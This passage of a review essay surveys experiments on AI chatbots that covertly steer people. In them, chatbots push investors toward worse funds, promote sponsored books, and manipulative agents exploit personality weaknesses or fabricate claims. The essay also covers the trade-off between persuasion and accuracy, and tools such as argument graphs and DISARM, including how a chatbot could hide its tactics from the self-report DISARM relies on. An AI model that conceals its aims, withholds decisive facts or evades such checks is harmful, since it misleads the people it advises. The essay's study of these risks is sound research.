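About 64% of the investors who had no advice chose the better fund. The others exchanged messages with an adviser that promoted a randomly chosen fund. For some, the adviser was a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers presented as either a neutral AI adviser or one from the investor's bank. Others had a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

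| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot lowered the share of investors who chose the better fund by about 29 percentage points when it promoted the worse one, and raised it by about 24 points when it promoted the better one. The 53-point gap between the two versions is very strong evidence of influence, because chance alone determined which version each investor got.

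Comparisons between kinds of adviser are less reliable. The researchers ran the conditions on different days, and the groups differed in age, occupation and region of origin. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the advantage of the bank's chatbot over the lay advisers. However, the professionals advised only 200 investors, and when they promoted the worse fund, their results did not differ significantly from the chatbots'. The evidence does not yet show that chatbots mislead people more effectively than professionals do.

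The chatbots also misled people who would have done well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 units, for whom B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted A. Some of this group may have chosen B simply because its management fee was a lower percentage, so although they scored higher on financial literacy, the result may not show that knowledge gives little protection. Choosing the lower fee was wrong for people who invested less, and only 28% of them chose correctly on their own. They gained most from a chatbot that promoted the better fund, with 74% choosing correctly after talking to the neutral version and 86% after the bank's.

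The chatbots' instructions are relevant to whether they manipulated anyone. The chatbot was instructed to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards its assigned fund, never to mention that it was committed to one, and to avoid calculations unless an investor asked for a simple one. Yet when the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, in 1,000 queries with randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99% of the time.

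A chatbot that promoted the worse fund therefore hid its aim and withheld a comparison that would have settled the question. This is manipulation on Nettel and Roque's account, and on Klenk's, because the chatbot would have promoted its fund whatever the reasons for or against it. Its individual statements may have been unobjectionable. Fees came up in about 91% of the chatbots' conversations, and because each fund is cheaper in one respect, a chatbot could always say something true in favour of the worse one. The case closely resembles that of the bank that mentions a refund but not its end date.

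The definition that requires the speaker to gain at the listener's expense covers only the bank's chatbot, because a participant who played the bank received £2.50 when the investor chose the promoted fund. Nobody profited from the neutral chatbot. Klenk's definition also covers the chatbots that promoted the better fund, since they followed the same instructions. Investors who used those chatbots mostly chose well, so an auditor who looked only at results would have missed the fault.

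The funds were fictional, but the investors' payments depended slightly on their choices. With the fees in the experiment and average growth, someone who invested all 100 units lost about 6p by choosing the wrong fund, while participants earned £4.46 on average. Investors most often sent only one message, which is reasonable when so little is at stake. The same proportional loss on £100,000 would be about £2,200, and a customer might then ask more questions or consult someone else. The experiment is good evidence that people accept bad advice when checking it is hardly worth the trouble, but weaker evidence about how often they would do so with their savings.

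### Disclosing the bank's interest

The researchers told investors using the bank's chatbot that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, and expected them to trust the chatbot less as a result. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of the bank's customers and 34.4% of the neutral chatbot's users still chose the better one. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 4 points, so the disclosure could have protected as many as eight or nine people in 100 without the experiment detecting it, but a large effect is very unlikely.

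The disclosure was also incomplete. It told investors that the bank had an interest but not which fund it favoured, and if they asked about the payment, the chatbot was to say that it didn't know the details. Careful investors could still have ignored the recommendation and weighed only the chatbot's arguments, because an adviser that recommends its favoured fund whether or not that fund is better gives no evidence by recommending it. Few investors seem to have done this.

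In *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the study, Fabian Herweg argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that what matters is the objectives built into a system and the interests behind it. That seems right, at least for this disclosure. A customer might make better use of a warning that identified the promoted product, and a study of book recommendations tested such a warning.

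### Sponsored recommendations

Companies have begun to put advertisements into chatbots. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was introducing them in ChatGPT and had said they would not alter the chatbot's replies. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tests what could happen if a company let advertisements alter the replies. 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if sponsorship had no effect on their choices.

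One group used a search engine that placed sponsored books first. The other four used one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which. The last column gives the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
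|---|---|---|
| Search engine, placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference to users' choices unless the researchers had told it to persuade. With the persuasive chatbot, the warning and the labels, which showed readers exactly which books it was promoting, reduced the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points. This reduction was not statistically significant, and the standard errors suggest that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The labels may therefore have helped a little, but they left most of the chatbot's influence in place. The chatbot sometimes presented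 sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced its influence much more than telling the reader about them did. When hiding its intentions, the chatbot tailored its praise less and described the other books more fully. Covert promotion still influenced the choices of far more people than placement alone did, and few of them could tell which books the chatbot had favoured.

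The covert version clearly involves hidden influence. The labelled version is more like Mike's announced guilt trip, since readers knew that the chatbot had a commercial aim and which books it concerned. It would probably not count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. But the models still raised doubts about the unsponsored books much more often than about the sponsored ones, which the researchers had picked at random. Warnings based on sponsorship rather than a book's content distort the reader's comparison, even when the sponsorship is labelled. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is a better guide to this case because it depends on whether an output misrepresents information.

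The experiment doesn't establish that readers made worse choices, because the sponsored books were picked at random and so were no worse on average than the others on offer. Some readers must have given up a book they would have chosen for themselves, and the replacement plausibly suited them less well, but nobody measured this.

The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and the researchers took this as a sign that persuasion had created genuine conviction. This reads too much into the result, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. When the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade. In those groups,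 about one in seven of the people who had kept a book changed their minds, compared with hardly anyone in the search group. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they had apparently not understood what the labels implied.

Participants believed they would receive the book, so the choice wasn't hypothetical. But they weren't spending their own money, and most people have little reason to choose a free e-book carefully. Larger purchases might turn out differently, according to the paper.

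### Hidden incentives and invented dilemmas

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people three imaginary situations each, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchases, one harmful product might not exist, another exceeded the buyer's budget, and the third was cheap at first but needed a subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

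There were three agents:

- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help.
- The manipulative agent secretly pursued one of the harmful options. Its prompt promised 100 points for getting the user to prefer that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and nothing for the good one.
- The strategy-equipped agent had the same incentive and also a list of manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and guilt trips.

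Sabour and colleagues counted a shift as harmful when someone's favourite changed from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Agent | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional | Shifts to the good option, purchases | Shifts to the good option, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
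| Strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The differences in harmful shifts between the neutral agent and the other two correspond to a Cohen's h of 0.64 to 0.68. Cohen's h is a standard measure of the distance between two proportions, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Some of the shifts did little damage, since swapping one bad product for another may not leave a buyer worse off. The share of people who finished with the good option as a favourite is more informative. For purchases, this was about 48% with the neutral agent and 15% to 16% with the other two.

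Each person contributed three answers, and the tests behind these comparisons treat the answers as if they came from different people, which makes chance seem a less likely explanation than it is. But Sabour and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, and the effect of the manipulative agents remained highly significant.

Giving an agent a list of manipulative tactics made no detectable difference to harmful shifts. This doesn't show that such tactics are useless, because the agent without the list could invent its own. Both agents also had each participant's personality test results and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with them.

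The agents meet most definitions of manipulation. They concealed their aim and looked for vulnerabilities to exploit, and their incentive did not depend on whether a user had good grounds for choosing an option. The strategy-equipped agent also fabricated information in about 4% of its messages about purchases. Participants noticed little of this, and most described the manipulative agents as helpful. However, 13% of those who discussed purchases with the manipulative agent, and 29% of those who did so with the strategy-equipped one, mentioned signs of influence without being asked about them.

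The evidence that people chose worse is less convincing than the evidence that the agents manipulated them, particularly for the emotional situations. For those, Sabour and colleagues decided which option was good using research on coping, which favours tackling a problem actively. But someone who prefers to avoid a difficult friend for a while isn't making an obvious mistake. The purchase scenarios specified the buyer's needs and budget, so a product that exceeded the budget was clearly a poor choice for that buyer.

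However, the participants were choosing for an imaginary buyer, from products without brand names, and lost nothing by choosing badly. They may therefore have agreed with the assistant after ten turns of conversation partly out of politeness, or because they believed the researchers wanted them to follow its advice. The comparison with the neutral agent removes some of this problem, since participants who used that agent also had an assistant to agree with. The products may not have been real, though, and the comparison can't show how many people would have paid for them.

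### Right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, while others exchanged messages with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, chance determined whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders could also earn money by succeeding, which makes them a fairer comparison than the unrewarded persuaders in many earlier studies.

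| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong one, while human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Liu and colleagues also report that when Claude promoted a wrong answer, people gave that answer 46% of the time. This figure overstates Claude's influence, since people working alone were wrong on about 30% of questions.

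A follow-up study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions. People working alone answered 75.3% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and fell to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. On the question types that both studies used, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the one between Claude and the human persuaders because the DeepSeek and human results come from separate studies.

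A persuader that knowingly argues for a wrong answer is trying to create a false belief, which is trickery on Noggle's account. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", than the human persuaders did, and these words statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Such confidence is misleading when the speaker has instructions to defend a wrong answer. The influence was partly open, because the researchers had told the quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". This warning didn't prevent the harm, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison, so nobody can say how much difference the warning made.

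People became harder to mislead over the ten questions. Claude's influence fell by about 1.6 points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not decline significantly when it argued for right ones. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Some of these people may just have been more knowledgeable or stubborn than the rest, but the same comparison with human persuaders showed almost no difference. People probably trusted Claude less after catching it defending an answer they knew was wrong.

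A bank's customer has fewer opportunities to test whether a chatbot is reliable. In a general knowledge quiz, a person already knows some of the answers and can use them to spot an unreliable partner. Someone who chooses one fund in several years, and never calculates what the other fund would have paid, may have no such way to check the chatbot.

The quiz had real but modest stakes, and nobody had strong feelings about most of the answers. People may more stubbornly defend beliefs that matter to them, or check an important fact elsewhere, which the quiz rules did not allow. The experiment clearly shows that a model can make people worse at a task they are trying to do well, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen when people can look things up.

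### Investors who seek confirmation

Chatbots can also influence people badly without being told to persuade. The AI panels that talked people out of correct predictions had no aim of their own, and a single chatbot can contribute to a mistake just by giving users what they ask for. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 374 people who made investment decisions for real payments. Some could consult a language-model chatbot, some could use a search engine, and some had no extra source of information.

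People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. They also seem to have found investing easier and felt more confident about their choices. But the chatbot helped them confirm and strengthen beliefs the researchers had induced earlier in the experiment. Although it had no bias of its own, users could prompt it to validate what they wanted to believe. A customer who asks a chatbot for five reasons why fund F is a safe choice will probably get them, and may count them as evidence even though she never asked for reasons against the fund.

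This isn't manipulation under most definitions, since nobody had a hidden aim or tried to lead the investors to a particular conclusion. It isn't clearly a worse choice either. Buying shares may be sensible for someone who had stayed out of the market only because it seemed complicated. A stronger belief does harm only if it is mistaken and the person acts on it. Damm and colleagues reasonably warn that confirmation-seeking can have detrimental consequences. People might also defend convictions they have held for years even more eagerly than beliefs they acquired minutes earlier in an experiment.

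The answer could change if a company trained its chatbot to please customers. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require intention, a chatbot manipulates a user when it gains reward by leaving her with a faulty belief. A chatbot that learned to agree because agreement earned higher ratings could then manipulate an investor by telling her she was right, even though she had chosen the conclusion herself.

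## Whether manipulative tactics persuade better than evidence

Sabour and colleagues gave one of their agents a list of manipulative tactics, but it misled people no more often than an agent without the list. This is surprising, because guilt and false urgency might be expected to give a speaker an advantage. If evidence persuades at least as well as such tactics, a bank loses little persuasive power by forbidding its chatbot to use them.

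### Whether arguing well costs anything

Researchers studied a version of this question long before language models. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) compared norms of good argument, mainly from pragma-dialectics, with meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. The table gives the average correlation between each practice and persuasion.

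| Practice | Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| Stating the conclusion in more detail | 18 | 0.10 |
| Identifying sources | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raising objections and refuting them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raising objections without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in persuasion. But they suggest that following these norms generally doesn't make persuaders less persuasive. O'Keefe doesn't claim that dishonest tactics never work.

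The last row suggests that good conduct and success can conflict, although O'Keefe thinks they don't. He regards raising an objection without answering it as a failure to defend one's position, but sometimes an honest adviser has no answer. If fund F's refund has ended, the bank's chatbot should say so, even though it can't refute the point. But a chatbot instructed to sell F would be more persuasive if it kept quiet.

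The experiments also varied the form of the arguments but not their truth. A chatbot could use invented figures and still state its conclusion clearly, name its sources and rebut every objection.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulative cues

Google DeepMind tested manipulative tactics directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, or divided imaginary money between a stable and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. Chance determined which option the material promoted and how participants learned about it:

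- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues to achieve it.
- Some talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to use cues. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The rest read cards that favoured one option, without a chatbot.

A manipulative cue is a recognisable tactic that counts as a sign of manipulation. After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose eight from El-Sayed and colleagues' work:

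- **False promises:** offering a reward that is very unlikely to materialise.
- **False urgency or scarcity:** pressing someone to act because time or supplies are supposedly short.
- **Appeals to guilt:** making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing.
- **Appeals to fear:** exaggerating a real danger or inventing one.
- **Othering and maligning:** setting "us" against "them" and unfairly blaming "them".
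- **Doubt in one's environment:** undermining trust in the people and institutions that inform someone.
- **Doubt in one's perception:** making someone question their own abilities, memory or grasp of events.
- **Social conformity pressure:** pushing someone to follow a group's norms.

Another language model looked for these cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. The rates are approximate, because the judging model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones. But it rated both sets of replies by the same standard, so the large gap between them is probably real.

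Giving a model a side to argue seems to be enough to make it use some manipulative cues. In simulated policy conversations, Gemini used them in 1.9% of replies when it only had to help someone decide, and in 22.3% when it had a hidden goal.

The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often people moved towards the promoted option. A view "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the promoted side. A view "strengthened" if it started at neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

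| Outcome | Told to use cues | Hidden goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Fund preference flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Fund preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Supplement preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Supplement preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

The researchers also measured whether people would act, for example by signing a petition or staking a bonus on their chosen investments. Counting these measures, the model instructed to use cues was significantly more effective than the one given only a hidden goal in three of 12 comparisons. In the policy conversations, the instructed model used cues in more than three times as many replies, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two models.

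This is weaker evidence against manipulative tactics than it looks. All three significant differences came from the fund and supplement conversations, where nobody counted the cues. The largest was among people who initially preferred the other supplement, of whom 55% changed sides in one group and 41% in the other. Even for policy views, the figures don't rule out an advantage of nine or ten percentage points in reversing people's opinions. Both models had hidden goals, so the experiment compared more manipulation with less and did not test manipulation against honest argument.

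On health, however, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened preferences less often than the cards did. The cards may have been unusually persuasive because they presented invented reviews from a focus group. People also found the model repetitive and rated its knowledge of supplements at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for policy. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick too closely to its instructions. The version told to use cues scored 3.3 for knowledge, so it may have persuaded more people partly because it was a better conversation partner.

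People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. A model might appeal to guilt when a user is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it.

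The results also may not carry over from one country to another. Indian participants' outcomes differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The eight cues don't cover every kind of manipulation discussed so far. For example, a chatbot that mentions F's refund but not its end date uses none of them.

### The persuasive power of information

In the largest trials of political persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). They gave the models one of eight instructions. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing,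 a method based on sympathetic listening and shared experience, both did worse than this basic instruction.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Giving the models information about the user added only about 0.4 points in total, which suggests that tailoring arguments to the user matters less than making many factual claims.

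*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides a more direct test by removing the facts. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. Ordinary conversations reduced belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A chatbot barred from using evidence or reasoned counterarguments still told people that the theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy, but it reduced belief by only 3.8 points. A chatbot instructed to inform people without trying to persuade them reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the ordinary one.

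In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland mainly with relevant facts and evidence. Chatbots that were barred from using facts were less persuasive.

Information also seems to explain why language models can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

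The researchers then limited a model to writing at human length and speed. This reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared. The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of information. But a separate analysis found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

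Facts can also move people to act. In another of the group's experiments, a model that explained what donations achieve raised gifts to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

None of these trials compared facts with guilt trips or false urgency. The alternatives were mostly methods that a reputable campaigner might use, so the trials show that information persuades well, but not that manipulative tactics persuade badly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success when persuaders discussed reasoning problems with people. This is also a correlation, but it is a reason not to conclude that only information works.

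Models also tend to use reasons and evidence when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on everyday topics with five models. They found at least one of 40 persuasion techniques in all but three of 7,657 ordinary replies. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of replies, compared with 23% of popular human comments on Reddit about the same questions. The human comments relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony.

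Nearly every reply counted as persuasive mainly because the list of techniques includes encouragement and logical appeals, which are hard to avoid when giving useful advice. Using a narrower list, DeepMind found cues in only 1.9% of replies when Gemini was simply helping a simulated user. Poungpeth and colleagues themselves note that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone.

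Their more troubling result is that when the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to think the matter over fell by about 18 percentage points, to 4%, even though logical appeals became more common.

Even a very persuasive model has to get people talking about its subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which basic income came up, although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt such conversations. This is less of a problem for a bank's chatbot, since customers come to it to discuss funds.

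### Evidence that is false

The same trials show that the information need not be accurate to persuade. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A listener would therefore have heard nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two, though also roughly twice as many accurate ones.

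Training for persuasion could also reduce accuracy. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade most, and had the system send that one. Among openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

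The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training models on successful conversations made them more accurate, though no more persuasive. Falsehood doesn't seem to help persuasion, either. Telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, although this is a rather weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the trade-off is that a model pushed to make more factual claims runs short of accurate ones.

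Listeners rarely notice inaccurate claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

This is a serious problem for accounts that distinguish persuasion from manipulation by its use of argument. A chatbot that sells F with 25 relevant claims, polite answers and named sources looks like a model of rational persuasion. It uses none of DeepMind's eight cues and invites the customer to judge the reasons for herself. But if ten of the claims are false, she is judging from bad information and may be less able to choose well than if the chatbot had merely flattered her.

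### Checking the premises

The natural reply is that judging an argument includes checking its premises, as the epistemic test already requires. On this view, the trials show only that a bad argument can look good, which argumentation theorists have long known.

The reply is correct but doesn't excuse the speaker. A company that keeps training its chatbot to persuade after learning that its accuracy is falling can't call the resulting errors honest mistakes.

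But the reply makes heavy demands on users. The conversations in the debating experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims in each. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take about 74 minutes. Users would also need a reliable source other than the chatbot and enough knowledge to recognise an answer.

Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test did no better than guessing, so users would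 probably do better on familiar subjects, though customers usually ask for advice because a subject is unfamiliar.

O'Keefe reports that strong arguments have a greater advantage over weak ones when people examine a message more closely. But the weak arguments in those experiments had visible faults, such as poor reasoning or trivial consequences. An invented fee can look exactly like a real one, so careful reading won't expose it.

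*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people less likely to believe false claims but gave them no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones, so a good experience with one chatbot may not prepare people for the next.

Users can reduce the work by checking a sample. If 30% of a chatbot's claims are false, someone who checks five at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one falsehood (1 − 0.7⁵). That would be a good reason to distrust the rest, but it wouldn't show which were false. A better method, based on argument graphs, is to check the claims on which the conclusion depends. A customer who is considering F because of its refund needs to confirm that the refund is still available, and can ignore what the chatbot says about the bank's history. It is difficult to know which claims matter, especially when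 a chatbot makes dozens.

It is even harder to detect when a chatbot misleads by leaving facts out. A customer can confirm that the bank began offering a refund in the spring without learning that the offer has ended. To find out, she would have to ask what the chatbot had left out, and then either get an honest answer or know where else to look.

The reply therefore explains what makes an argument good, but it doesn't show that users should do all the checking. Whoever makes a claim already has the burden of proof, and the bank can check its chatbot's claims against its own records far more easily than a customer can.

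## Detecting, disclosing and limiting manipulation

Customers can check only a few of the claims a chatbot makes, so researchers and lawmakers have looked for other protections. A program can show users the arguments it used or flag manipulative tactics as they appear. Evaluators can compare a model's influence with the effect of fair discussion, and governments can ban manipulation. These remedies rely on different ideas of manipulation, so each misses different cases.

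### Showing users the argument

*Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots* (Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans, 2023) proposes that a persuasive chatbot should end each conversation by showing the user an argument graph. The graph contains every argument either side made, with arrows showing which arguments attack which. Labels give the source of each chatbot argument and any persuasive strategy it uses, such as an appeal to emotion or authority. The user rates how ethical each argument was, from 0 to 1, and the designers can remove arguments that score badly.

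In their example, a chatbot recommends meditation to the head of a start-up, who claims to be too busy. Two of the chatbot's five replies link to a web page, and the graph marks the other three as unsourced. In one of those three, the chatbot says that many athletes and chief executives swear by meditation. The graph labels this as an appeal to similarity and emotion, but it is also an appeal to popular opinion. The graph doesn't show whether the chatbot ignored successful people who don't meditate.

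The proposal works best if manipulation means hiding one's methods, which is part of what Nettel and Roque call dissimulation. Al Anaissy and colleagues also list incomplete information as a form of manipulation, but their graph can't show it, because it includes only arguments that someone presented.

If the customer brings up fund F's expired refund herself and the chatbot doesn't correct her, the graph shows her the chain c → b → a and correctly names her as the source of c ("new customers have F's fee refunded"), but it doesn't show d ("the refund ended last month"). The graph would be more useful if the chatbot had claimed that the refund was still open, because the graph would then have to show a source for that claim or show that there was none. Even then, she would see this only at the end of the conversation, when she might already have signed.

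The bank could instead display every argument in its store and mark those the chatbot didn't use. The customer would then see d, with an arrow pointing at the argument she had relied on. If the store is large, the display should begin with any unused arguments that would change the verdict on F, or she might overlook d. A language model has no complete list of arguments to display, but the bank could at least add the current terms of each fund.

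Al Anaissy and colleagues did not test their graph on users, but they expect it to increase trust and perhaps make users easier to persuade. That would be bad for a customer whose graph lacks d. They also describe an experiment on genetically modified food by Altay and colleagues. People who could see all the objections and rebuttals at once changed their attitudes more than people who clicked on the objections that interested them, apparently because the first group spent longer reading. An honest system might therefore lose little persuasiveness by setting out its whole case.

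### Flagging tactics during the conversation

Warnings may be more useful while the user can still act on them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's tactics during the conversation. They define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, so revealing the objective should help to counter the manipulation.

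The interface, DISARM, interrupts after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, how it may work on the reader and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows the share of replies that used a tactic. An earlier version had a more detailed panel, but the 12 volunteers who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it. A full argument graph could have the same problem.

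In the main experiment, 488 people in the US each chose a topic and asked a chatbot for advice about it. The chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Some participants, chosen at random, used DISARM. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was, and how confident they were.

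| Average result | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief towards the chatbot's goal | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (out of 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

DISARM reduced the shift in belief by about 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 16). This is a much better result than Greubel and colleagues got by telling investors that a bank had an interest in their choice. A likely reason is that DISARM described the hidden incentive and pointed to the words that served it, whereas the investors weren't told which fund the bank favoured.

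The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests. The researchers' interface told people that the chatbot was manipulative, so some may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds. Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, and acknowledge that they can't tell which helped. A simple banner advising people not to trust the chatbot might have worked just as well.

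The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether warnings help people distinguish good advice from bad. Researchers could test this by attaching mistaken warnings to an honest chatbot and measuring how much good advice people reject. There is some reason for concern, because trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups during the study, and the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used DISARM.

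The biggest practical obstacle is that DISARM relied on the chatbot to report its own tactics instead of detecting them. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named any tactic it would use, and the interface took its labels from the plan. A bank would have little reason to provide such a plan. If it penalised its chatbot for flagged replies, the chatbot might also learn to leave tactics out of the plan while still using them.

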